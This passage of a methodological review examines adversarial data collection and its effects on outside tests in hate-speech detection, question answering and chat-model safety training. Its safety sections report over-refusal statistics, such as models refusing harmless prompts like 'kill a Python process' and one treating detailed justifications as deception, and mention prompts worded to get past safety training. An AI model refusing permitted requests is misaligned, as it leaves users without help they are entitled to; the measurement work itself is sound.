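E2 leads on the equal average, where E3 comes last of the three retrained models. Pooling puts E3 first, because text items make up 87% of the pool and E3 has the best text score of the three. The order of E2 and E3 depends on the weight w given to emoji. E2 is 1.5 points better on emoji and E3 is 0.3 points better on text, so they tie when

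1.5 × w = 0.3 × (1 − w), or w = 1/6

E2 scores higher than E3 overall only when emoji content gets more than one-sixth of the weight. The right weight depends on how much of the content a model will process contains emoji. In two older Twitter datasets that Kirk and colleagues examined, 7.4% and 14.7% of hateful tweets contained emoji, which would favour E3. But E2 leads by about nine items on emoji and E3 by about twelve on text, so neither ranking is reliable. Kirk and colleagues also see no clear best model among the three.

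The published pooled figures contain a discrepancy. Weighting E0's two accuracies by the number of items gives

(4,119 × 0.828 + 593 × 0.585) / 4,712 = 0.797

and not 0.786. An earlier working-paper version by Kirk and colleagues has the same 0.786. The pooled figures for the other models are also 0.2 to 0.3 points below their weighted means, which is more than rounding would explain. Recalculating all four leaves E3 in first place, but it reduces the improvement from E0 to E3 from 2.8 points to 1.9.

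### The old rounds as an outside check

The text test sets stayed fixed and came from an earlier project, but they are a weaker outside check than an unrelated collection of posts would be. Annotators wrote them to fool earlier models, so they are not a sample of ordinary text. The training portions of the same four rounds also stayed in the training mix throughout, and Kirk and colleagues kept the old upsampling, including 100 copies of the second text round. The text rounds therefore made up well over half of E1's training mix, while the emoji round made up about a tenth, even though it was also copied 100 times. As with SNLI and MNLI, steady scores here show that the model kept its performance on text like its earlier training data, not that it can handle other kinds of text.

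HateCheck comes closer to such a test because its cases were not in the training data. Accuracy on it was 0.956 for E0 and 0.961, 0.955 and 0.966 for the three retrained models, so there is no sign that retraining did harm. But HateCheck also consists of short template sentences, and prompts in the second text round had covered many of the same weaknesses.

Later work still uses this kind of check. *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (2024) describes four adversarial rounds of German hate speech, after which macro F1 rose by almost 20 points on both the project's own test set and the German version of HateCheck. The HateCheck gain is good evidence of improvement on simple cases from outside the rounds, but it doesn't show whether accuracy on everyday posts held steady. Kirk and colleagues also report no scores on ordinary posts, or on held-out parts of the 11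 older datasets still in their training mix.

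## Question answering: a randomised comparison of adversarial and standard data

When Kirk and colleagues retrained their model on an emoji round, they added more data, and that data was adversarial, so either the amount or the type of data could have changed the model's scores on the old text sets. Separating the two effects requires a control model trained on the same amount of new standard data. Question-answering researchers have run this comparison, randomly assigning question writers to produce either adversarial or standard data.

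The task is span extraction, in which a model reads a passage and a question, then marks the words in the passage that answer the question. The best-known dataset is SQuAD, with about 88,000 training questions that crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia passages.

### Adversarial questions, alone and mixed with SQuAD

In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) collected questions against three target models of increasing strength, all trained on SQuAD: BiDAF (an older model without large-scale pretraining), BERT and RoBERTa. A worker wrote a question and highlighted the answer, and beat the model if the F1 overlap between their answers was 40% or less. Workers beat BiDAF 59% of the time and RoBERTa 44% of the time. Each target has 10,000 training questions and 1,000 test questions, all of which beat the model. No target had trained on the questions written against another, so these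 are three separate collections rather than successive rounds.

As a control, Bartolo and colleagues used 10,000 SQuAD questions about the same passages. The table shows F1 on held-out SQuAD questions, averaged over ten training runs.

| Training data | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 SQuAD questions | 82.7 | 82.8 |
| 10,000 that fooled BiDAF | 80.6 | 80.0 |
| 10,000 that fooled BERT | 75.7 | 75.1 |
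| 10,000 that fooled RoBERTa | 71.7 | 72.1 |
| All of SQuAD (87,599) | 86.9 | 86.3 |
| All of SQuAD + BiDAF questions | 87.2 | 86.7 |
| All of SQuAD + BERT questions | 87.1 | 86.7 |
| All of SQuAD + RoBERTa questions | 87.1 | 86.5 |
| All of SQuAD + all three sets | 87.2 | 86.9 |

Training on adversarial questions alone lowered SQuAD scores, and the loss was larger when the questions targeted a stronger model. RoBERTa lost 2.8 points when trained on questions targeting BiDAF and 10.7 when trained on questions targeting RoBERTa. Training on the whole of SQuAD plus any of these sets of questions gave slightly higher scores than training on SQuAD alone. BiDAF's SQuAD score fell much further, from 54.3 to about 20, when it trained only on adversarial questions, but stayed within a point of 54.3 when it trained on the mixtures.

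This test favours the control, because the control's training questions come from the same collection as the test questions. Two outside datasets give a fairer comparison. Natural Questions contains questions that people typed into Google, and DROP contains questions that require comparison or arithmetic.

| Training data | Natural Questions: BERT | Natural Questions: RoBERTa | DROP: BERT | DROP: RoBERTa |
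|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 68.2 | 62.8 | 28.9 | 39.4 |
| Fooled BiDAF | 69.8 | 66.9 | 50.6 | 55.4 |
| Fooled BERT | 65.7 | 63.6 | 47.6 | 52.6 |
| Fooled RoBERTa | 62.4 | 61.6 | 47.4 | 51.2 |

On Natural Questions, the BiDAF questions were better training data than SQuAD, and RoBERTa lost only 1.2 points when trained on the hardest set, compared with 10.7 on SQuAD. Much of its loss on SQuAD therefore probably reflects unfamiliarity with SQuAD's style of question. This unfamiliarity doesn't explain why scores still fall as the target model gets stronger.

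Doubtful answers may contribute to that decline. Three other people tried to answer each development and test question, and at least one agreed with the writer on 88% of the BiDAF questions, 85% of the BERT questions and 83% of the RoBERTa questions. Bartolo and colleagues removed the rest from the development and test sets but not from the training sets. If the training questions were similar, 12% to 17% of them had answers that none of three other people would have given. But the agreement rates differ by only five percentage points across the three sets, which seems too little to explain the whole decline.

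### Assigning the writers at random

*Beat the AI* compared its adversarial questions with an equal number of SQuAD questions on the same passages, but different people had written the SQuAD questions several years earlier. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) removed that difference in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They randomly assigned workers to write questions to fool BERT, questions to fool ELECTRA, or questions with no model to fool, all from the same passages. The groups should therefore differ on average only in their task, which makes it much easier to attribute a difference between models trained on their questions to the adversarial task.

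The researchers then trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA on sets of equal size and tested them on older adversarial test sets and 12 external datasets. The external datasets include BioASQ, which contains biomedical questions, and SearchQA, which pairs quiz clues with snippets from web searches.

On the adversarial tests, RoBERTa scored 6 to 10 points higher on exact match when trained on questions that had fooled BERT than when trained on the same number of standard questions. The benefit therefore extended beyond the model the question writers had worked against. Adversarial test sets tend to lower the target model's score most, and Phang and colleagues found signs of this in the *Beat the AI* data too. That bias matters less here because Kaushik and colleagues compared RoBERTa with itself, changing only the training data.

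On the external sets, by contrast, BERT did significantly better on 9 of the 12 when trained on standard questions than when trained on adversarial ones. On BioASQ, for example, it scored 35.1 with standard questions and 23.5 with adversarial ones. At the usual 5% level, chance would produce fewer than one significant difference in 12 comparisons on average, so chance is a poor explanation for nine.

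DROP was an exception because people also wrote its questions against a model, BiDAF, so it is external but not standard data. In a sample of 100 DROP questions, Bartolo and colleagues found that about 60% involved a comparison. The large DROP gains in *Beat the AI* are consistent with the dataset's adversarial origin. Whether adversarial training appears to help or hurt on "outside" data therefore depends partly on how many of the outside sets are themselves adversarial.

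### Why a drop needs a control

RoBERTa's scores on SearchQA are an example of a drop that a researcher could easily misread. Kaushik and colleagues started with a model trained on existing questions (the "original data" in the table below) and added new questions of each kind.

| Training data | Fooling questions written against BERT | Fooling questions written against ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|
| Original data only | 39.7 | 39.7 |
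| Original + standard questions | 36.0 | 39.3 |
| Original + fooling questions | 28.2 | 38.3 |

In the BERT column, the score falls by 11.5 points after the addition of fooling questions. But it also falls when the new questions are standard:

total fall = 39.7 − 28.2 = 11.5

fall with standard questions = 39.7 − 36.0 = 3.7

extra fall with fooling questions = 36.0 − 28.2 = 7.8

About a third of the drop therefore comes from adding new questions of any kind. Someone who compared only the old and new models would have attributed the whole drop to adversarial data.

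The first column's result does not generalise to ELECTRA, where the extra fall is only one point. The harm therefore depended heavily on which model the writers were trying to fool. The two standard additions also differ by 3.3 points. A gap of that size on SearchQA could come from the particular questions or the training run, so it is weak evidence about the collection method.

The DynaSent project had no such control, so some of its losses on Yelp and Amazon reviews may also have come from adding any new data at all. Nie and colleagues came closer to such a control for natural language inference by replacing standard data with adversarial data while keeping the total fixed.

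### How successful questions skew the mix

Selecting for success changes the proportions of different kinds of question. Let wₖ be the share of kind k among all the questions people write, and eₖ the target's error rate on that kind. Its share among the successful questions is then

wₖeₖ / Σ wⱼeⱼ

where the sum covers every kind. Suppose that 90% of questions have answers stated almost word for word in the passage, and the target fails 5% of them. The other 10% ask for a comparison, and it fails half. Comparisons then make up

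(0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.05 / 0.095 = 53%

of the successful questions, although they are only a tenth of what people wrote. A model trained on the successes gets far more practice with comparisons and far less with ordinary questions. Real writers skew the mix further, because they see what works and write more of it.

In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo and colleagues labelled 100 questions from each dataset and found that the passage stated the answer almost literally for 57% of SQuAD questions, but only 8% of those that fooled BiDAF. The figure for Natural Questions was 42%, much closer to SQuAD's. The adversarial sets also had fewer questions beginning with "when" or "how", and fewer answers that were dates, names or numbers. Kaushik and colleagues also found a skewed mix of question types in their own data.

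The skew depends on the target model's weaknesses. Comparison questions made up 11% of the questions that fooled BiDAF, 1% of those that fooled BERT and 3% of those that fooled RoBERTa, although the exact shares are uncertain because the samples contained only 100 questions. The higher share may be why the BiDAF questions gave the best results on DROP. Differences in the models' weaknesses would also explain why questions written against BERT and ELECTRA had such different effects on SearchQA.

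A further comparison by Kaushik and colleagues supports this account. They also built training sets from a random sample of all the questions the adversarial groups had written, including those that failed to fool the model. These sets usually produced better models than sets containing only the successful questions. The writers and instructions were the same, so the difference comes from discarding the failures. This suggests that asking people to fool a model does less harm than training only on the questions that succeed. Nie and colleagues' training sets included questions that the target model had answered correctly, which may be one reason why the fixed-set scores in Adversarial NLI held up well.

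### A second trial with the opposite result

In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) tested whether a program that suggests questions could help annotators. They assigned workers at random to 20 settings. Two of these, one standard and one adversarial, had no such program. Each setting produced 2,000 valid questions about passages from the same pool, and they trained ELECTRA on each set. The F1 scores below include results on several of the 12 external datasets that Kaushik and colleagues used.

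| Test set | Standard questions | Adversarial questions |
|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | 61.5 | 66.9 |
| Natural Questions | 58.9 | 65.4 |
| NewsQA | 51.7 | 57.2 |
| SearchQA | 16.5 | 36.6 |
| DROP | 28.1 | 43.4 |
| Average of all 12 | 52.0 | 58.8 |

This time, training on the adversarial questions gave higher scores than training on the standard ones on all 12 evaluation sets, though by only 0.1 points on the version of SQuAD among them. On the regular SQuAD development set, the standard questions gave the higher score, 85.7 to 85.0. After Bartolo and colleagues added 2,000 SQuAD questions to each training set, the adversarial data gave the higher score there, 89.3 to 88.9.

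The average gain of 6.8 points is probably too high. SearchQA contributes a quarter of it, and scores on that set jumped around from one setting to another. Standard data scored 16.5 without a question-suggesting program but 23.3, 37.4 and 26.3 with three versions of one. The three versions, all trained on SQuAD questions, allow a steadier comparison:

| Version of the program | Average of 12, standard | Average of 12, adversarial |
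|---|---|---|
| Suggests its likeliest questions | 53.6 | 57.6 |
| Suggests questions the target gets wrong | 54.3 | 55.0 |
| Suggests questions the target is unsure of | 53.2 | 58.4 |

Here the adversarial groups led by an average of 3.3 points. The size of the gain is uncertain, but its direction is clear because all 16 adversarial settings had a higher average than any of the four standard ones.

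The conflict with Kaushik and colleagues most plausibly arises from how the studies treated failed attempts to fool the model. The target in *Models in the Loop* was an ELECTRA model already trained on a great deal of adversarial data, and workers fooled it with only 1.9% of their questions. Bartolo and colleagues kept every valid question, so the target had correctly answered about 98% of the questions in the adversarial training set. The workers had an incentive to write difficult questions, but the questions were barely selected for the target's errors. This is close to the random sampling that worked better in the earlier study.

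Other differences could matter too. Bartolo and colleagues point out that adversarial data tends to help more when there is little training data, and 2,000 questions is very little. They also tuned their models partly on adversarial development questions, which may have favoured the adversarial groups. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time. For now, the two trials support only the fairly narrow conclusion that questions written to fool a model can make good training data for outside tests if the failed attempts are kept, but can make poor training data if only the successful ones are used.

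### Mixing protects what is in the mixture

Mixing in standard data preserved SQuAD scores in *Beat the AI*, but this remedy has limits. RoBERTa's SearchQA score fell from 39.7 to 28.2 even though all of its original data was still in training. As with SNLI and MNLI, continued training on SQuAD questions protects SQuAD scores, but not necessarily scores on SearchQA's quiz clues.

Mixing can also help on such outside sets. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021) compares RoBERTa trained on SQuAD with RoBERTa trained on SQuAD plus all 30,000 training questions from *Beat the AI*. Exact match was about the same on SQuAD (84.1% and 84.4%), but rose from 16.0% to 20.6% on SearchQA and from 40.5% to 54.4% on Natural Questions. This model started from a much lower SearchQA score than the one in the randomised study, so it had more room to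 improve and less to lose. The comparison also lacks a control trained with another 30,000 standard questions, which might have produced some of the same improvement, especially if they came from sources other than SQuAD.

A model can improve greatly on old adversarial questions and remain nearly as easy to fool with new ones. In this experiment, the extra questions doubled RoBERTa's F1 on the test set written against RoBERTa, from 26.4 to 53.1. But when new workers, randomly assigned to a model, tried to fool it, the average verified error rate fell only from 20.7% to 17.6%.

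It is unclear how much adversarial data a mixture can contain before performance falls. Adversarial data made up 10% to 26% of the mixtures in *Beat the AI* and half of those in *Models in the Loop*, with no loss on SQuAD. *Deceiving Question-Answering Models* (2024) reports that retraining the language model T5 slightly improved performance until the adversarial share reached about 30%, above which performance fell. But a program made those adversarial examples by altering words in existing SQuAD items, so the figure may not apply to questions that people write.

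Model size may also matter. In *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (2026), after training on a mixture with 19% adversarial examples, a small version of ELECTRA fell from 78.2% to 62.9% on SQuAD, while a larger version rose 4.5 points to 90.0%. The adversarial examples had a distracting sentence added to the passage. The paper concludes that a large enough model faces no trade-off, but its mixture contained 10,570 SQuAD questions, the same number as SQuAD's public development set. If those were the development questions and the test also used them, the larger model could have improved because it had already seen the answers.

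### Later models and longer collection

No published study appears to have repeated the randomised comparison with large language models. *How the Advent of Ubiquitous Large Language Models both Stymie and Turbocharge* (2024) examines how people write adversarial questions now that such models are common, but leaves training on those questions to future work. The adversarial test questions remained difficult for some time. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports substantially lower scores on adversarial question answering than on SQuAD, both before and after the models' final stages of training.

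Research on difficulty gives some indirect evidence that a narrow selection of training data is still a problem. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used results from thousands of language models to rank the items in six datasets by difficulty. Training on only the easy or only the hard items did not bring consistent gains across all difficulty levels. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) reports a similar pattern in mathematics, where a smaller model learned from a larger one's feedback on its answers. Very easy and very hard problems both produced large gains, and their final averages were less than two points apart, but a varied mixture generally did better than either.

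These results are consistent with the idea that selecting only examples that a target model fails narrows what a model learns. They don't test that idea, because a hard problem is not the same as one that a person designed to exploit a particular model. They also don't show that the losses Kaushik and colleagues measured in models from 2019 and 2020 would be as large today. Current models learn from far more varied text before question-answering training, and they usually write their answers instead of marking words in a passage.

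The randomised study also covered only one round. The target models were never retrained on the questions that had fooled them, so writers had no reason to target other weaknesses and make their questions more varied. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* explored that possibility by continuing for 20 rounds.

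## Safety training of chat models and fixed tests of harmless requests

Question-answering models trained only on questions that an earlier model had answered incorrectly did worse on several outside tests. Developers of chat models run a similar risk when they train a model to refuse requests that previously drew harmful answers, because the model may learn to refuse anything that sounds like those requests. Researchers call the refusal of harmless requests over-refusal and measure it with fixed sets of harmless prompts.

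### XSTest and the two error rates

Someone who asks how to "kill a Python process" wants to stop a computer program, but the question shares a word with requests about violence. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, wrote 250 harmless prompts of this sort, 25 for each of ten types, such as words with two meanings or crimes in video games. They then made small edits to produce 200 harmful prompts for contrast, such as "kill a person". The two halves give two error rates:

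over-refusal rate = harmless prompts refused / all harmless prompts

harmful compliance rate = harmful prompts answered / all harmful prompts

A model can easily avoid all harmful compliance by refusing every request, or all over-refusal by answering every request. The results below are percentages and count partial refusals as refusals.

| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
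| Llama 2, original system prompt | 59.6 | 0.0 |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 29.6 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 1.6 | 64.0 |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 18.8 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4 | 8.4 | 0.5 |

A system prompt is the instructions that a developer places before every conversation. Meta removed Llama 2's system prompt after criticism, including in an early version of this study, and the model's refusals of harmless requests halved without any retraining. Comparisons of models before and after safety training therefore need to use the same system prompt.

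A fixed test also has to keep the same grader. Llama 2 with its original prompt had an over-refusal rate of 59.6% when people graded its answers, 48.4% when the grader was a search for phrases such as "I cannot", and 36.0% when it was GPT-4. All three methods ranked the five models in the same order, but switching from people to GPT-4 between two versions of a model would produce a large apparent improvement even if the model's behavior had not changed.

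Röttger and colleagues think models over-refuse because words like "killing" appeared mostly in harmful contexts in the models' safety training data. They could not check this because the data was not public.

### OR-Bench and its hard subset

*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger, machine-generated test. One language model wrote harmful prompts and rewrote each into five milder ones, and three other models voted on which were harmless. This produced 80,000 harmless prompts. The test also includes 600 harmful prompts to detect models that answer everything.

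Across 32 models, the refusal rates on harmless and harmful prompts had a rank correlation of 0.89, so models that refused more harmful prompts usually refused more harmless ones too. Three successive versions of GPT-3.5 show the same trade-off (figures in percent).

| Version | Refused, all 80,000 harmless | Refused, hard subset | Answered, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 34.7 | 57.4 | 5.3 |
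| June 2023 | 2.4 | 38.4 | 7.9 |
| January 2024 | 0.9 | 12.7 | 37.9 |

Cui and colleagues conclude that OpenAI reduced over-refusal at the expense of safety. On the full set, though, nearly all of the reduction came with the June version, which answered only slightly more harmful prompts. With the January version, the refusal rate on harmless prompts fell by another 1.5 percentage points, while the share of harmful prompts answered rose by 30 points.

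The hard subset contains about 1,000 prompts that at least three of a group of leading models had refused, so it has the same bias as an adversarial round. Claude 3 Opus, which was in that group, refused 9.0% of the full set and 91.0% of the hard subset. The largest Llama 2 model, also in the group, refused slightly fewer prompts than the smaller Llama 2 models on the full set but more on the hard subset. Cui and colleagues suspect that the way they selected prompts caused this reversal, and say that the full set is closer to normal use.

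Selecting for refusals can also concentrate labelling mistakes. By their estimate, fewer than 2% of the prompts that pass the vote are really harmful. Suppose the selecting models refuse 90% of those and 5% of the harmless ones (invented rates). The share of harmful prompts in the hard subset would then be

(0.018 × 0.90) / (0.018 × 0.90 + 0.982 × 0.05) = 25%

and a quarter of the "errors" would be correct refusals. The true share is unknown, but Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the subset may contain harmful or debatable prompts.

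### Adding harmful requests, with and without harmless lookalikes

The clearest recent experiment compares a model before and after a single round of safety training. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, took 5,000 harmful prompts worded to get past safety training and sampled 64 answers to each from Llama 3 8B. They kept the 2,388 prompts that sometimes drew a harmful answer. They then trained the model on either the hardest half of these or a random half, paired with the model's own safe answers.

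In a second version, the harmful prompts alternated with an equal number of lookalikes, which have the same style but ask for nothing harmful. The lookalikes used in training came from source A. Control models were trained on the same amount of ordinary harmless data. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts answered and of harmless prompts refused.

| Training data | Harmful answered | Lookalikes refused, source A | Lookalikes refused, source B | Plain harmless refused |
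|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.5 | 22.4 | 20.2 | 4.5 |
| Control | 12.8 | 32.4 | 28.4 | 4.7 |
| Hardest harmful | 2.1 | 83.8 | 80.4 | 32.0 |
| Random harmful | 3.1 | 78.6 | 74.3 | 35.7 |
| Control, double amount | 13.6 | 30.5 | 24.2 | 5.5 |
| Hardest harmful + lookalikes | 5.1 | 49.0 | 51.2 | 14.3 |
| Random harmful + lookalikes | 7.9 | 30.0 | 39.8 | 16.7 |

Training on only the hardest harmful prompts raised refusals of source A's lookalikes by 61.4 points. Refusals rose by 10.0 points in the control, so further training of any kind could account for about a sixth of the increase. On plain harmless prompts, refusals rose to about a third after training on the harmful prompts but hardly changed in the control, so the harmful data clearly caused that increase.

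Mixing in lookalikes partly reversed the harm. When they were mixed with random harmful prompts, the model refused 30.0% of source A's lookalikes, about the same as the matching control. But its refusal rate on source B's lookalikes was still 15.6 points higher than the control's, and it refused three times as many plain harmless prompts as the control. Testing only on source A would have missed this remaining harm. As with question answering, the mixture helped most on the kind of prompt it contained.

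Model size mattered too. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on the same kind of mixture refused 52.4% of source A's lookalikes, compared with 15.2% for its control. Mixing also made both models answer more harmful prompts, an increase of 2 to 6 percentage points.

That trade-off may depend on the harmless training data. *FalseReject* (2025) presents training data designed to reduce over-refusal and reports that models trained on it resisted attempts to extract harmful answers at least as well as before.

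Other studies have found similarly large losses on XSTest. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) compares a reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with two safety-trained versions of it. The original refused 1.6% of the harmless prompts (4 of 250), while the safety-trained versions refused 36.4% and 41.2%. *TRACE* (2026) describes a training method with adjustable strength. From the weakest setting to the strongest, the average success rate of attacks spread over several messages fell from 31.3% to 23.6%, while over-refusal on XSTest rose from 12.2% to 47.5%.

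### Successive updates at OpenAI

Commercial developers' work is closer to the successive rounds of a dynamic benchmark, because they keep finding failures and updating the same product. In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model after working with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the updated model with the August version on two new categories. The share of answers that broke no policy rose from 50.7% to 97.6% for unhealthy emotional reliance on the chatbot, and from 27.3% to 92.6% for signs of delusion or mania.

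These gains probably overstate the improvement. OpenAI built both tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August version started with low scores, as any target model does on the round of examples collected against it. A model that refused to discuss feelings at all would also score well on both tests, and the addendum gives no refusal rate for harmless requests.

It does include one fixed test of general ability, SimpleQA, which has about 4,000 short factual questions. Accuracy fell from 46% to 44%, and the rate of false answers rose from 49% to 52%. If the two scores came from separate samples, each difference would have a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the rise in false answers probably does not come from the choice of questions. Over-refusal is an unlikely cause, because the share of questions with neither a correct nor a false answer fell from about 5%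 to 4%. The update may have changed more than safety behaviour, and OpenAI provides no control to separate the causes.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on its August update, contains a longer series of results. OpenAI ran successive default models on the same difficult conversations and measured the percentage of answers that broke no policy.

| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant | May update | June update | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
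|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 84.4 | 87.5 | 93.7 | 93.4 |
| Sexual content | 83.6 | 98.9 | 97.0 | 91.4 |
| Gore | 60.4 | 79.7 | 82.7 | 76.5 |

Scores on self-harm improved and then held, while scores on sexual content and gore lost part of their gains in August. OpenAI treats these losses as real differences. They could come from forgetting or from the change of model, since GPT-5.6 Sol is not just GPT-5.5 with more training. These tests again count only disallowed output, so they can't show whether the earlier gains came from refusing too much.

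### Both rates at Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, regularly publishes both rates. For its system card (a report on a model's testing) for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, it tested models in seven languages, with and without its website's system prompt. The figures are percentages.

| Model | System prompt | Harmful answers to harmful requests | Harmless requests refused |
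|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | None | 2.54 | 0.35 |
| Opus 5 | None | 3.66 | 0.09 |
| Opus 4.8 | Website's | 1.21 | 0.55 |
| Opus 5 | Website's | 1.46 | 0.47 |

Without a system prompt, the newer model refused fewer harmless requests but gave more harmful answers. With the prompt, it gave fewer than half as many harmful answers and refused five times as many harmless requests. Reasoning may explain some of that shift, since Opus 5 always reasons before answering on the website but did so in only part of the test without the prompt. The trade-off in XSTest is still visible, though both rates are now far lower.

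Changes in refusal rates are hard to detect when the rates are close to zero. When Anthropic replaced Opus 4 with Opus 4.1 in August 2025, the rate of safe responses to harmful requests rose from 97.27% to 98.76%. The rate of refusals of harmless requests went from 0.05% to 0.08%, but the margins of error were larger than the difference.

Anthropic generated a harder set of 70,000 harmless prompts for the Opus 4.6 system card of February 2026. The prompts are ordinary questions with long justifications or an academic setting added.

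| Model | Refused, original set (%) | Refused, harder set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.09 | 8.50 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.26 | 6.01 |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.68 | 0.04 |

Sonnet 4.5 goes from best on the original set to worst on the harder one. The harder set is only in English, but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 had the lowest refusal rates on the English part of the original set, so language doesn't explain the reversal. Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5 tends to treat a detailed justification as an attempt to deceive it. The original set had too few prompts with such justifications to reveal this tendency.

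The original set has changed as well. Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless prompts in its system card, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on that card. By February, Anthropic had added new prompts and languages, and the same model refused 0.83%. Opus 4.6 refused 0.68% on this new version, so refusals fell between the two models. Comparing the figures from each model's own card would wrongly suggest that they tripled, from 0.23% to 0.68%. Anthropic makes the correct comparison possible by rerunning older models on the new version. OpenAI also reruns earlier models, and warns that scores from older cards are generally not comparable because its policies, graders and datasets change.

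### Training on the same kind of prompt

A fixed test stops being external once a developer trains on it. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes a method that trains on XSTest's 250 harmless prompts. The paper classes its XSTest results as tests on familiar data and adds other over-refusal sets. Only those sets can show whether the improvement carries over.

Removing the exact test prompts from training would not be enough to make XSTest external again. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that paraphrases and synthetic data can still lead a model to the right answers. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) distinguishes such leaks from overtraining on the type of task. Over-refusal tests are especially exposed to overtraining because the standard remedy for over-refusal is to train on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones,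 which is what XSTest consists of. The gap between the two sources of such prompts in the experiment by Gupta and colleagues suggests how much this can matter.

A developer can also fit a model to a test without training on any of its prompts. Early in the training of Opus 4.6, Anthropic noticed the model refusing too many harmless prompts, traced the problem to prompts with images and corrected it. Using a test this way is sensible, but a score that has guided training is no longer an independent check on the finished model.

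XSTest has also become easier for chat models. Cui and colleagues report that Llama 3 70B already answered nearly all of its harmless prompts properly. A good score now provides little information, though a bad one can still reveal excessive refusals, as it did for the two safety-trained reasoning models.

### When the policy on refusals changes

Over-refusal tests also depend on agreement about what a model should answer. GPT-4 fully refused 16 of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, and 13 of those asked for private details of fictional characters. Röttger and colleagues suggest that OpenAI might accept such refusals to be strict about privacy. If so, those 13 refusals followed policy, and GPT-4's error rate was 3 out of 225, or 1.3%, on the other nine types of prompt, rather than 6.4% overall. The sentiment datasets have a similar mismatch over "neutral".

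Policies can change quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful cybersecurity activity as those for earlier models, and that this could hinder harmless users. It chose to start with strict safeguards and loosen them later. A rise in refused security questions after such a decision results from the policy and doesn't show that the model has lost the ability to answer them. Many tests would miss this rise. Anthropic, for example, runs its refusal tests without the extra safeguards in its products.

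Scores for general ability can change for the same reason. Under Anthropic's protective policies, Claude Fable 5 passes some requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a news article from June 2026, reports that this happened on about 8% of the tasks in one set of general tests, mostly science questions. The testing company Artificial Analysis counted the older model's answers. Another company, Vals AI, published two scores, one that included those answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Neither method measures how well Fable 5 itself would have answered.

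Researchers can separate a change in policy from a change in errors by labeling the fixed prompts under both the old and new policies and scoring both models against each set of labels. Suppose the old model refuses 10 of 250 harmless prompts. The developer then decides that models should refuse 25 of the 250, and the new model refuses those 25 and 6 others. Under the old labels, over-refusal rises from 4.0% to 12.4%. Under the new labels, models should answer 225 of the prompts. If 2 of the old model's refusals were among the 25, it wrongly refuses 8 of the 225 (3.6%), while the new model wrongly refuses 6 (2.7%). The new model makes fewer errors under the new policy, but users get answers to 21 fewer of the 250 prompts.

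## Twenty rounds of collection and an independent expert test set

The randomised question-answering study found losses on outside datasets after one round of adversarial collection, and a single round can also lower accuracy on outside datasets in natural language inference. *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* (2023) reports that further training on round 1 of Adversarial NLI raised a model's accuracy on that round from 21% to 44%, but lowered its accuracy on SNLI from 90% to 82% and on MNLI from 86% to 77%.

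Wallace, Williams, Jia and Kiela argue that one to three rounds are too few to show the benefits of adversarial data, because each round covers only some of what a task requires. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, they collected 20 rounds of adversarial data for natural language inference and compared it with an equal amount of standard data.

### Three ways to collect 11,000 examples

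The study's three arms used the same ten premise paragraphs and the same starting model. In the standard arm, writers had no model to fool. In the fixed-target arm, they tried to fool a model that never changed, and in the updated-target arm, they tried to fool one that the researchers retrained after every round. Each arm collected 550 examples per round, or 11,000 over the twenty rounds, an average of 1,100 per paragraph.

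The fixed-target arm is needed to separate the effect of the adversarial task from the effect of retraining. Without it, if the updated-target arm beat the standard arm, either could be the cause.

### A test set from outside all three arms

A test set drawn from any one arm would favour models trained on that arm's data, as the SQuAD test favoured the control model in *Beat the AI*. Choosing examples because a target model gets them wrong causes further problems. Phang and colleagues found that AFLite, which automatically filters out easy items, keeps too many items on which human annotators disagree, so comparisons between models depend on the most disputed labels.

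Wallace and colleagues therefore built a separate test. Experts wrote 1,000 examples about the ten paragraphs with no model in the loop, and the team removed 21 whose labels were unclear. People scored 93.2% on the test, so a model that scores in the low nineties has little room to improve.

The test is neutral in that nobody chose its items because a model got them wrong. But three of the paper's authors wrote most of it, and they knew what the study was testing. They may have written items that resembled good adversarial examples more than ordinary ones, which would have favoured the adversarial arms.

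### The lead changed hands

After the first four rounds, the model trained on standard data had the highest score on the expert test. Its accuracy then levelled off, while the updated-target arm kept improving and ended with the highest score. The study also trained ALBERT, another pretrained language model, on the three datasets. The table gives the final accuracies in percent.

| Model | Standard | Fixed target | Updated target |
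|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | about 78.9 | not stated | 84.4 |
| ALBERT | 83.1 | 84.6 | 85.8 |

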